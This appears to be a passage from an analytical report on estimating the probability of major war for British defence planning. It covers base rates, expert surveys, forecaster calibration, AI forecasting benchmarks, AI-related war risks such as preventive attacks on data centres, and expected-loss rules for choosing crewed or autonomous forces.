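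Narrowing the event leaves far fewer cases. Since 1945, the clearest cases of Britain fighting the forces of other states are Korea, Suez, the Falklands and two wars against Iraq. Five wars in about eighty years is a rate of roughly 6% a year, which gives 48% over ten years. If a "major" war has to be against a great power, only Korea qualifies, because British troops fought the Chinese army there. One war in eighty years gives 12% over ten years. Dear's 20%, read as a ten-year figure, falls between the two. It describes a safer world than the one Britain has lived in since 1945 if he would have counted all five wars, but a more dangerous one if he would have counted only Korea.

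NATO and Russia have not fought a war since the alliance began in 1949. A base rate of zero would implausibly imply that they never will. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without. After 77 peaceful years, the estimate becomes 1/79, or about 1.3% a year and 12% over ten years. Some statisticians prefer to add half a year of each kind, which halves the ten-year figure to about 6%. The data cannot show which method is better. The long peace shows that the annual risk was probably not as high as 5% or 10%, but it cannot distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. Even the count of zero depends on the definition of war, since Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea.

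Relying on a base rate also means assuming that war is as likely now as it was in the past, but the present may be more dangerous. In *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026*, an annual study from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Stares (2025) notes that there are now more armed conflicts than at any time since the Second World War, and that a growing share are between states. Forecasters usually start with the base rate and adjust it for such evidence. The historical record does not show how large the adjustment should be, so forecasters who agree on the history can still disagree widely about the next ten years.

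### Statistical models of conflict

Researchers try to make that adjustment systematically with statistical models. One of the most developed is ViEWS, an early-warning system run by academics in Uppsala and Oslo. It uses data on recent violence, political institutions, the economy and population to forecast monthly deaths in fighting for each country, up to three years ahead. Covering so many countries and months gives the researchers thousands of outcomes against which to test the forecasts.

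Most of those outcomes concern civil wars and insurgencies. Recent violence is the best guide to future violence, so these models are much better at predicting whether a war will continue than whether one will begin in a peaceful country. The data are even less useful for estimating the likelihood of a war between nuclear powers, which probably depends on what a few leaders believe about each other. No dataset records those beliefs. Three years is also too short a horizon for most decisions about equipment, although it is long enough to help a ministry decide how much ammunition to stock.

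### What experts expect

Most published figures on the likelihood of the wars that dominate defence planning come from surveys. Stares and his staff used social media to gather suggestions of possible conflicts, and in October 2025 chose thirty that seemed plausible and harmful to American interests. In November they sent the list to about 15,000 officials, academics and other specialists, and about 620 replied. In the results, each conflict has one of three levels of likelihood for 2026: high (probable to highly likely), moderate (an even chance) or low (improbable to highly unlikely).

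*Five Takeaways From CFR's 2026 Conflict Risk Assessment* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) reports that respondents gave an even chance to armed clashes between Russia and at least one NATO member, and to a severe crisis over Taiwan involving the United States. They thought a confrontation between China and the United States in the South China Sea was unlikely. They gave 28 of the 30 conflicts a likelihood of 50% or more.

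The scale probably inflates some of these numbers. A specialist who thinks the chance of a clash is 30% has no suitable level to choose and may pick the middle one. The events are also less serious than a reader might assume from the headlines, since an exchange of fire between two patrols could count as an armed clash, and a crisis over Taiwan need not involve any fighting. Only about 4% of the people invited took part, and they may be more worried than those who didn't.

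In November and December 2025 the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries about the next ten years. About half of them were American and three quarters were over 50. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within the decade. More than 40% expected another world war, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts. The most recent figure for a direct war between Russia and NATO comes from the previous edition, *Welcome to 2035*, published in February 2025, in which 45% agreed that one would happen within ten years, up from 29% a year earlier.

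These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Suppose 70% of a panel think an attack on Taiwan has a 60% chance, and the other 30% think it has a 10% chance. Then 70% will say they expect an attack, but the panel's average probability is 45%. If everyone thought the chance was 51%, the whole panel would say they expect one. Aylward and colleagues do not report how confident each person was, except that 21% "strongly" agreed about Taiwan.

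| Event | Period | Figure | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major conventional war involving Britain, undefined | Not stated (February 2026) | About 20% | One person's probability | Dear, to the House of Commons Defence Committee |
| World war among great powers on several fronts | By 2036 | Over 40% | Share of respondents who expect it | Aylward and colleagues |
| Armed clashes between Russia and a NATO member | During 2026 | Even chance | Experts' rating on a three-level scale | Stares |
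| Direct military conflict between Russia and NATO | Ten years from the previous survey | 45% | Share of respondents who expect it | Atlantic Council |
| Severe crisis over Taiwan involving the United States | During 2026 | Even chance | Experts' rating on a three-level scale | Stares |
| Chinese attempt to take Taiwan by force | By 2036 | 70% | Share of respondents who expect it | Aylward and colleagues |

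Two forecasts in the table seem inconsistent under the formula for combining years. If armed clashes between Russia and NATO had an even chance of happening in a typical year, the chance over ten years would be 99.9%, yet fewer than half of the Atlantic Council's respondents expected direct conflict within a decade. The two groups may have had different events in mind, or they may have seen 2026 as an unusually dangerous year, or one of them may be wrong.

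Changes in the answers can also be misread as changes in the danger. The share of respondents expecting an attack on Taiwan rose from 50% to 65% and then 70% in successive surveys. Aylward and colleagues describe this as a sign that an attack is becoming more likely, but it shows only that more respondents expect one. Over the latest year, the share expecting somebody to use a nuclear weapon within a decade fell from 48% to 22%. The real danger can hardly have halved in twelve months, so changes in mood, or in who replied, probably account for much of the movement.

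The survey is more useful for comparing the same people's forecasts of related events. Of those who expected a world war, 43% thought it would begin over Taiwan or in the seas nearby. They made up about 18% of all respondents, while 70% expected an attack on the island. Most of those who expected an attack therefore did not expect a world war to start there.

Government assessments seldom fill the gap in longer-range estimates. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2026), published in March, deals mainly with threats over the following year.

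Groups of practised forecasters produce estimates closest to the form that a planner needs. During the American hostilities with Iran in 2026, Sentinel, a team that monitors global risks, gave a 39% chance that the United States would put more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July. Its published range of 20% to 55% shows how uncertain the team was. If the troops did go in, the team thought there was an 80% chance that hostilities would end between May 2026 and June 2030, so even with the fighting under way it could not say whether they would last weeks or years.

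### How accurate officials and forecasters have been

National security officials tend to be far too sure of themselves when they answer quickly. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges. The participants came from more than forty NATO member and partner countries. Each participant estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

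Statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Those judgements would have an average Brier score of about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Statements given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The errors were larger at the high end, so the officials were especially prone to believe things that were false. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgement. Two minutes of training improved their results significantly.

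Most of the questions were about present facts, and the officials had no time for research. Friedman found the same bias in the questions about future events, and in answers given in words such as "likely", but he presents the results as a measure of intuition, and considered assessments may be better. He cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East that Canadian intelligence analysts made as part of their work. Those analysts were underconfident, meaning their probabilities should have been closer to 0 or 100%. One smaller American study found that intelligence estimates on nuclear proliferation began overconfident and improved with time, and another found both overconfidence and underconfidence.

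Several things could explain the difference between the Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials. The analysts specialised in one region and had time to think. Their questions may also have been easier, since an analyst who regularly reports on a country will often forecast things that are nearly certain. Dear's estimate is more like the judgements in Friedman's survey, because an MP wanted a number on the spot. People who fill in think-tank questionnaires are in much the same position. If they share the officials' tendency towards false alarms, the even chances in the table are too high.

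IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the largest test of forecasting about international politics, a tournament held from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited more than 2,000 people, who made nearly a million forecasts. Its organisers called the small group with the best records "superforecasters". Friedman reports that the participants as a whole were moderately overconfident. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, a far smaller error than the officials made.

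Neither specialist knowledge nor that kind of practice seems to substitute for the other. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on existential risk. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 shorter-range questions that had closed by mid-2025.

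### AI systems as forecasters

Dear told the MPs that his company, Cassi, had the world's leading forecasting model, and that AI could now predict events as well as superforecasters. Later results have largely supported him. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) ranks Cassi's system first among the AI entrants on the institute's leading test. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also too close to the superforecasters for the institute to detect a difference. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for recent information on each. Several language models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and sets a final probability.

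ForecastBench generates some of its questions automatically from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of political violence. It takes the others from forecasting platforms and betting markets, and these often concern one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first named entrant to rank above superforecasters on the market questions, where judgement matters more, though its lead could easily be due to chance.

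Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in the outcome, but the institute accepts the point and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that entrants can see the market's price when they answer a market question, and can do fairly well by copying it. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, Dominus found that no entrant had clearly beaten the price by August, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters had come closest. Their similar scores may therefore be due in good part to the market price, which both could see.

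A contest run by Metaculus avoids both difficulties, because people and AI systems answered the same new questions without seeing the other side's forecasts. Ten professional forecasters faced a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions that closed between January and May 2026. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points a question, a margin small enough that it could be due to chance. A year earlier they had won by about 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, but they had three days for each question and the AI systems had an hour and a half. Cassi's entry came sixth among the AI systems, but its score was too close to the leaders' for the order to mean much.

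The best AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that close within a few months. They also cost little to run and can update hundreds of forecasts a day, which no panel of experts could do. A defence ministry could reasonably use them to watch for signs of a crisis.

### From the next few months to the next decade

None of these contests has tested forecasts of war ten years ahead. Metaculus's questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions that have closed so far are mostly those with the shortest periods. Most questions in the IARPA tournament closed within a year. The existential-risk tournament has results for only 38 questions, which looked about three years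 ahead.

A good record on short-term questions is almost no evidence that a forecaster has accurately estimated the chance of a rare war, even when the questions are about that war. Suppose three forecasters put the chance that NATO and Russia will go to war in the next three months at 0.1%, 0.56% and 2%. If the three months pass peacefully, their Brier scores are 0.000001, 0.00003 and 0.0004. All three are close to the perfect score of zero, and the differences would be too small to notice in an average with other questions. Yet if each forecaster's quarterly figure held for ten years, the chance of war over that period would be about 4%, 20% or 55%, and a minister could not use the scores to decide which of these to plan for.

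Waiting for ten-year forecasts to close would not solve the problem, because a researcher would need about seventy separate decades of evidence to establish with ordinary statistical confidence that the risk of a war is 20% a decade and not 10%. Dear's claim that the risk has doubled from 10% to 20% may be right, but nobody could confirm it by counting wars. Researchers can get more cases by pooling many pairs of rival states, but they then have to assume that the history of other rivalries is a fair guide to this one, which people dispute.

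Forecasting a few months ahead probably also takes different skills from forecasting ten years ahead. Over a few months, the best guess is usually that things will stay as they are, and two thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus contest ended in "no". Metaculus instructed its own AI systems to put extra weight on the status quo because the world mostly changes slowly. Over ten years, leaders die, alliances shift and armies acquire new weapons. A forecaster who has learned to expect little change may do well in most quarters but still be poor at judging how likely an exceptional quarter is.

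As with AI, a ministry can gather evidence sooner by asking forecasters each year about smaller events that could lead to war, such as whether Russian forces will kill a NATO soldier on alliance territory or whether Chinese ships will turn back merchant vessels bound for Taiwan. Forecasters must still use judgement to estimate the chance that such an incident would grow into a war, and this is the part of the estimate they have practised least.

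## How an AI forecast and a war estimate combine

A defence ministry most needs to know the chance of fighting a war in which advanced AI matters. To work this out from a forecast of AI and an estimate of the likelihood of war, planners also have to judge whether one event makes the other more likely, and which will probably come first.

The figures in the first two parts of this section are illustrative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a defined AI capability, such as an uncrewed submarine that can complete a sixty-day patrol, will exist within ten years, and a 20% chance that Britain will enter a major war in that time. The 20% is Keith Dear's estimate, but he did not state a period, so the ten years is added here.

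### The chance of both

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability of both, called the joint probability, is then the product of their probabilities. Here it is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

If the events are not independent, planners need a conditional probability, the chance of war on the assumption that the capability arrives:

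P(capability and war) = P(capability) × P(war, given the capability)

Suppose war has a 30% chance if the capability arrives within the ten years and a 10% chance if it does not. The total chance of war is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is still 20%. But the chance that the capability arrives and war occurs is now 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%.

| Outcome after ten years | Independent | War likelier with the capability |
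|---|---|---|
| Capability and war | 10% | 15% |
| Capability, no war | 40% | 35% |
| War, no capability | 10% | 5% |
| Neither | 40% | 45% |

Two advisers could therefore agree on both figures, 50% and 20%, and still disagree about how often a war would involve the new technology. Those two figures alone allow a joint probability anywhere from zero to 20%. A ministry also has to ask its forecasters for the conditional figures, and can check that their weighted average equals the stated total.

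The conditional figures also show how a change in the AI forecast should affect the war estimate. If better evidence raised the chance of the capability from 50% to 80%, and the risk of war stayed at 30% with the capability and 10% without it, the total risk of war would rise from 20% to 26%. AI would not necessarily have caused the extra risk. Intense rivalry between states could make them spend more on AI and make them more likely to fight, in which case stopping the AI project would leave much of the danger in place.

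### Which comes first

The joint probability that war breaks out and the capability arrives within the decade does not depend on which happens first. If war breaks out in the second year and the capability arrives in the ninth, both have happened within the decade, but the forces had to enter the war without the capability.

To work out the order, assume that the two events are independent and that each has a constant hazard rate. In continuous time, the rate that gives a probability p over ten years is −ln(1 − p)/10. That is 0.0693 a year for the capability (call it a) and 0.0223 a year for war (call it w). The chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(a+w)t). For war to come first at that moment, neither event can have happened yet, and war must then begin in the next instant, which has probability w dt. Adding up all the moments in the decade gives:

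P(war comes first) = ∫₀¹⁰ w e^(−(a+w)t) dt = [w / (a + w)] × [1 − e^(−10(a+w))]

The first bracket is war's share of the combined hazard, 0.0223/0.0916, or about 24.4%. The second is the chance that at least one of the events happens within ten years, 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. Multiplying them gives 14.6%, so 14.6 percentage points of the 20% war risk fall before the capability arrives and the other 5.4 fall after it.

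Of the 14.6 points, 10 come from cases where the capability does not arrive during the decade and 4.6 from cases where it arrives after the war has begun. The split is uneven because a 50% chance of arrival by the end of the decade means a much lower chance in the early years. Averaged over the ten years, the chance that the capability already exists is about 28%.

A force that delays replacing its old equipment until the technology is ready would therefore face nearly three quarters of the decade's war risk while waiting. In practice the share would be higher. If building the equipment and training people to use it took five years after the capability first appeared, only 1.4 of the 20 points of risk would fall after the force was ready.

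Constant hazard rates are convenient but not very realistic. Anyone who forecasts AI by extending a trend expects little chance of success until systems get close to the required level, and a much greater chance afterwards. If the capability could not arrive in the first five years but still had a 50% chance of arriving by the tenth, 17.4 of the 20 percentage points of war risk would come before it. More of the war risk also comes before the capability if the danger is concentrated in the next few years. With a 4% risk of war in each of the first five years and 0.4% in each of the next five, as in an earlier example, about 16.7 of the 20 points come before it.

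The split changes most if the capability itself makes war more likely. Suppose its arrival triples the yearly risk, and the total over the decade is still 20%. The risk would be about 1.5% a year before the capability arrives and 4.3% after, and the 20 points would divide almost equally between the two periods. Planners who want to know how dangerous it is to wait therefore need some idea of how AI affects the risk of war.

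### Attacks to stop a rival's AI

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways in which competition over AI could lead to war. Automated forces could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two states might each believe they would win. A state might also attack because it expected a rival to overtake it.

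An attack of this last kind is called preventive. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined whether AGI could provoke one in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper. They assumed that technical progress would continue and asked how leaders would respond. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes their framework's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

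The chance of war depends partly on the kind of shift leaders expect in the balance of power. They have most reason to attack if they think AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead.

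But leaders will act on what they believe, and a mistaken fear can start a war as easily as a correct one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, in which participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive American response. Leaders who could lose cities might be more careful than participants in a game.

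The second variable is whether an attack would work. Advanced AI now depends on large data centres, which are hard to hide. Clark quotes the RAND researchers' advice to disperse and harden these centres, so that an attacker could not stop a project by destroying a few buildings. Even a successful attack might only delay the project, since the victim would still have its researchers and could rebuild.

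The third factor is the harm an attack could cause. Hackers can damage a rival's computers without killing anyone, and states already tolerate a good deal of this. A missile strike on American or Chinese soil could bring retaliation and possibly nuclear war, which might cause the national defeat the strike was meant to prevent.

The framework's last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because the rival will attack or because it will make intolerable demands once it is stronger. If they do, fighting early looks better to them. A leading state could try to convince others that it would not abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that this would be hard if rivals were nearly certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and use it against them. It would be easier if they were unsure, because modest reassurance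 might then be enough to stop them attacking.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent somebody else's. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. If these conclusions are right, the danger comes at least as much from the country that is ahead as from the one falling behind. Britain, as a US ally, could be drawn into a war that Washington started.

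Neither version's summary gives a number for "low". If it means that AGI adds two percentage points to the risk, the 30% and 10% in the earlier example should be nearer 21% and 19%. The chance of both the capability and war would then be 10.5%, close to the 10% for independent events. A planner who accepts the RAND conclusion can treat the two events as independent to a first approximation, at least for preventive war, but one who thinks leaders will come to believe in explosive growth and permanent supremacy should not assume independence.

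Preventive attacks also make the conditional figures harder to interpret. If a state attacks a rival's AI project and stops it, the expectation of AI has caused a war, but the war occurs without the capability, so it raises the 10% figure rather than the 30% figure. A war to preserve a monopoly comes after at least one country has AGI, so it raises the 30% figure. Forecasters who ask only how AI affects the chance of war may miss this difference, which matters to a force that expects to fight with the new technology.

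### A worked chain of probabilities

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence for fear of being dominated. Delaney, who also worked on the AIR-10 forecast, broke this argument into three steps in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and put probabilities on it, taking China as the saboteur.

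| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months, given the step above | 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war, given both steps above | 60% |

The chance of all three steps happening is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Each probability already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the calculation does not require the steps to be independent, though Delaney describes them as largely so. By the table's definitions, the delay of at least six months comes with the second step, which has a 42% chance of being reached, but Delaney presents the 25% as the chance that these events slow AI by that much.

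The difference of about 17 points covers the cases in which China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are the cases most likely to end in a major war, but Delaney does not estimate how many would. The essay also gives no dates for the steps, so a ministry could not add the result to a ten-year estimate of war.

The inputs are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney gives good reasons to doubt each. Many influential people in China are sceptical that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might expect to copy American advances soon after they appeared, and would have no obvious moment to strike because AI improves gradually. But attacks could start with hacking and escalate in stages, which would let each government test the other's resolve. Delaney also thinks that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries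 were already fighting over Taiwan, so a war that began for other reasons could become a war about AI.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects enforcing limits on AI through threats of attack and proposes mutual restraint instead. If governments adopted that approach and rivals believed their promises, the figures in the second row of Delaney's table and in the RAND framework would fall. No government has yet tested whether such promises would hold once one side was clearly ahead.

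### Faster and more confused crises

AI can also affect the risk of war well before AGI arrives. The best-documented recent case comes from the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

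American forces prepared to intercept a ship but called the operation off after officials found that an AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), summarising CNN's account. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". The US command responsible for the Middle East did not immediately comment.

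Biddle (2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, The Intercept) adds that the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and stresses that the model was under direct human supervision. He relies on CNN for the incident, so his article does not confirm it independently. His headline also overstates the evidence. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, but China might have answered with only a protest, and people caught the mistake before anyone boarded.

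Intelligence services also make this kind of error without AI. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and a search found none. To show that AI has raised the risk, researchers would have to know whether such false alarms have become more frequent, or whether officials are now slower to question them. One case can't settle either question, but the chatbot case does make the danger more concrete, because the mistake involved an ordinary chatbot and an analyst who believed it, and required no technical breakthrough.

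Handing decisions to machines would be riskier still. Rendall and colleagues note that several nuclear states have promised to keep people in control of launches, but doubt that all of them would keep that promise. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that partly automated retaliation, and a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might want something similar.

The same researchers also list ways in which AI could make war less likely. It could help inspectors check that states are obeying arms-control agreements, and give leaders advice less distorted by fear or anger. Faster economic growth might leave states with less to fight over. A forecaster could reasonably judge war less likely with advanced AI than without it. For the next few years, though, the dangers look easier to bring about than the benefits, because a ministry in a hurry can buy a chatbot right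 away but needs its rivals' cooperation to verify a treaty.

### How a war over Taiwan could delay AI

War can also change the AI forecast. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China could well invade Taiwan for older reasons before either side takes AGI seriously, whereas most AI forecasters treat such a war as something AI might cause. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that AI depends on, so a war there would probably slow AI progress everywhere.

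The post is undated, but it gives Xi Jinping's age as 72, so it was written between June 2025 and June 2026. Users of Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, then put the chance of an invasion at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post's author, who claims no expertise on China, thought 22% was a little high and had bet against it. A blockade, which could also interrupt the supply of chips, probably did not count as an invasion in these markets.

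Together, the two market figures imply a risk of war of about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029. The order-of-events formula then gives a rough estimate of whether war or AGI would come first. If the 10% risk applied to every year from the start of 2026, and AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by the start of 2033, close to the Metaculus median, there would be about a 39% chance that war came first, a 37% chance that AGI did, and a 24% chance that neither happened by 2033. These numbers depend on a thin market and a loose definition of AGI, but they support the post's main point, because a war could come before AGI even if it was not very likely.

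How long a war would delay AI is much less clear. The post cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a forecast from another source that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The illustrative capability had a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If war began after three years with the capability still missing, and caused no delay, the chance of it arriving in the remaining seven years would be 38%. A 20-month pause would reduce that to 31%, and a 15-year collapse would reduce it almost to zero.

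An invasion of Taiwan might not hurt the United States and China equally. The United States would lose Taiwanese chips but would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. It would presumably stop selling chips to China, whose own production is less advanced but would be hard to stop without bombing. The post's author therefore thinks the United States might keep its lead in computing power, but is unsure. China could also threaten Taiwan without invading, and win better access to chips as part of a settlement.

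War may speed up some kinds of AI while slowing others. A government at war will pay for drones and targeting software that it would not have bought in peacetime, and these need far less computing power than the largest models. A Taiwan war could therefore delay AGI but speed up the development of uncrewed patrol boats. Forecasters have to judge separately for each capability whether war would speed it up or slow it down.

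If war delayed the capability in the earlier example, the two events would be less likely to both happen within the decade. In the extreme case, a war would stop all progress for the rest of the decade. The 4.6% chance that war comes first and the capability follows would then fall to zero. This would reduce the chance of both events from 10% to 5.4%, and the chance of the capability from 50% to about 45%.

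Whether a ministry should make that correction depends on how the forecaster arrived at 50%. Somebody who extends a trend in AI progress usually assumes, often without saying so, that chip factories will keep working. That forecast is conditional on the factories working, and planners should lower it to allow for war. If the forecaster has already allowed for a war in Taiwan, lowering the forecast again would count that risk twice. The post recommends that forecasters state whether they have allowed for war.

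The two calculations may also involve different wars. China could invade Taiwan without drawing Britain in, which would delay AI without adding to the 20%. A war between NATO and Russia would add to the 20% but might not affect the chip factories in Taiwan. A single figure for "major war" hides this difference, so a ministry would do better to estimate the probability of each war separately.

AI can raise the risk of war while war delays AI, and the two effects can partly cancel out. Even if they left the joint probability at exactly 10%, the events would not be independent, because both effects would still influence which came first. If war comes early, when a waiting force is least prepared, each effect also makes it more likely that the war happens without the capability.

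### Forecasts of the world after AGI

A few forecasters have tried to estimate conditional probabilities directly. In July 2024, the Metaculus user will_aldred opened *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (2024), one of a series of such questions. By about late October 2025, 34 forecasters had put the probability that deterrence would no longer hold at 30%. In about early November, 59 forecasters gave 6% on another question in the series, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024). About 60 forecasters gave 8% on a related question about a third world war.

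The 30% and the 8% need not conflict, because a state could lose its ability to deter a nuclear attack and surrender, or accept a rival's protection, without a world war. The groups of forecasters also differed, and with only 34 people a few confident answers can move the result. The estimates are now a year old, and any update would reflect the unusually fast progress in AI since then.

The figure for world war is of little use without an estimate of the risk if AGI does not arrive. If the 8% applies only to the five years after AGI, it amounts to about 1.7% a year. That would be alarming if the same people thought the risk without AGI was 0.5% a year, and reassuring if they thought it was 3%. The series does not include a matching question about five years without AGI. The words "will there have been" in the question's title could also cover a world war that began before AGI arrived, which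 would not be evidence of how AGI affected the risk.

The questions on deterrence and AI companies are due to close on 1 January 2036, which may be too early to judge them. If AGI arrives in 2033, the Metaculus median, the five years after its arrival will not end until 2038. A ministry could also get answers sooner here by asking narrower questions. It could ask the same panel for the chance of a named war within three years if an uncrewed vessel completes a stated mission by the end of 2027, and for the chance if none does. Whichever condition came true, the ministry could score one of the answers by the end of 2030.

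## How the combined estimate can guide what forces to buy

A probability is useful to a defence ministry only if a different figure would change what it buys. Often the purchase would be the same, and officials can then stop arguing about the forecast. To check, they have to write down how much they would lose by buying each kind of force if they turned out to be wrong about AI.

### When the forecast changes the purchase

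Suppose a ministry can buy a force built around crews, a force built around autonomous systems, or a mixture. AI counts as "fast" if autonomous systems can do the force's main jobs by the time the force has to fight, and "slow" otherwise. The losses below are invented, in arbitrary units that cover both military harm and wasted money.

| Force | Loss if AI is slow | Loss if AI is fast |
|---|---|---|
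| Crewed | 0 | 10 |
| Autonomous | 8 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 3 |

The mixed force never looks ideal in hindsight, because part of it is always the wrong kind. But nobody has the benefit of hindsight when signing the contract. If p is the probability of fast AI, the expected losses are:

- Crewed: 10p
- Autonomous: 8(1 − p)
- Mixed: 3

The crewed force has the lowest expected loss when 10p is less than 3, which means p is below 30%. The autonomous force has the lowest when 8(1 − p) is less than 3, which means p is above 62.5%. The mixed force is best between these thresholds. An adviser who puts fast AI at 35% and one who puts it at 60% should therefore recommend the same purchase, even though they disagree a good deal about the technology. Research that moved the ministry's estimate from 40% to 55% would not change this decision.

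Outside that band, the probability determines which force to buy. At 10%, the crewed force has an expected loss of 1, against 3 for the mixed force. At 80%, the autonomous force has an expected loss of 1.6, against 8 for the crewed force. A ministry that estimated 10% when the evidence justified 80% would therefore choose the crewed force, with five times the expected loss of the autonomous one. Errors close to a threshold increase expected loss much less. At 25%, buying the mixed force instead of the crewed one adds only 0.5.

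Some purchases have no middle option. A single submarine is either crewed or uncrewed, and with only those two choices the threshold is 44%. The advisers' estimates of 35% and 60% fall on opposite sides of it, so they would have to settle their disagreement. The navy has more flexibility with a fleet, because it will order its SSN-AUKUS boats over many years and could leave the design of the later ones open until it knows more.

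The losses deserve as much scrutiny as the forecast. If the expense of running two kinds of force raised the mixed force's loss from 3 to 4, it would be best only for probabilities between 40% and 50%, and at a loss of 4.5 it would never be best. Ministers may also think a loss of 10, which could mean national defeat, is far more than three times as bad as a loss of 3. Squaring the losses is a crude way to represent that view, and it makes the mixed force best for any probability between 9% and 86%.

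If all these losses arise only in war, the chance of war scales them equally, so it does not change which force is best. The ministry then needs the chance that AI is fast if war happens. In the previous section's example, a capability had a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, which would favour the mixed force. But only 5.4 of the 20 percentage points of war risk, or 27%, came after its arrival, and that share is just low enough to favour the crewed force. If the capability's arrival tripled the yearly risk of war, the share would be about half, and the mixed force would be best again. A ten-year calculation suits drones and ammunition better than submarines, which spend most of their service lives beyond those ten years.

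### Planning without a single probability

Many planners would rather not start from p. In scenario planning, they describe several futures and work out how a force would perform in each. This makes officials consider possibilities they would otherwise dismiss, but they still need a rule for choosing a force when different futures favour different forces.

Minimax regret is such a rule. A planner's regret in a given future is the loss from the force she bought minus the loss from the best force she could have bought. In the table, the best choice in each future loses nothing, so the regrets equal the losses. The largest regret is 10 for the crewed force, 8 for the autonomous force and 3 for the mixed force. The planner buys the mixed force because its largest regret is the smallest of the three.

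A planner who uses minimax regret needs no forecast, but she also has to ignore good evidence when she has it. If fast AI had a 1% chance, the crewed force's expected loss would be 0.1, and minimax regret would still favour the mixed force, whose expected loss would be 3. Minimax regret can also lead to a different choice from minimising the worst loss. Suppose that if fast AI arrived, it would make the world more dangerous and add 6 to every force's loss. The worst losses would be 16 for the crewed force, 8 for the autonomous and 9 for the mixed, so a planner who wanted the smallest worst loss would choose the autonomous force. The regrets would not change, so minimax regret would still favour the mixed force.

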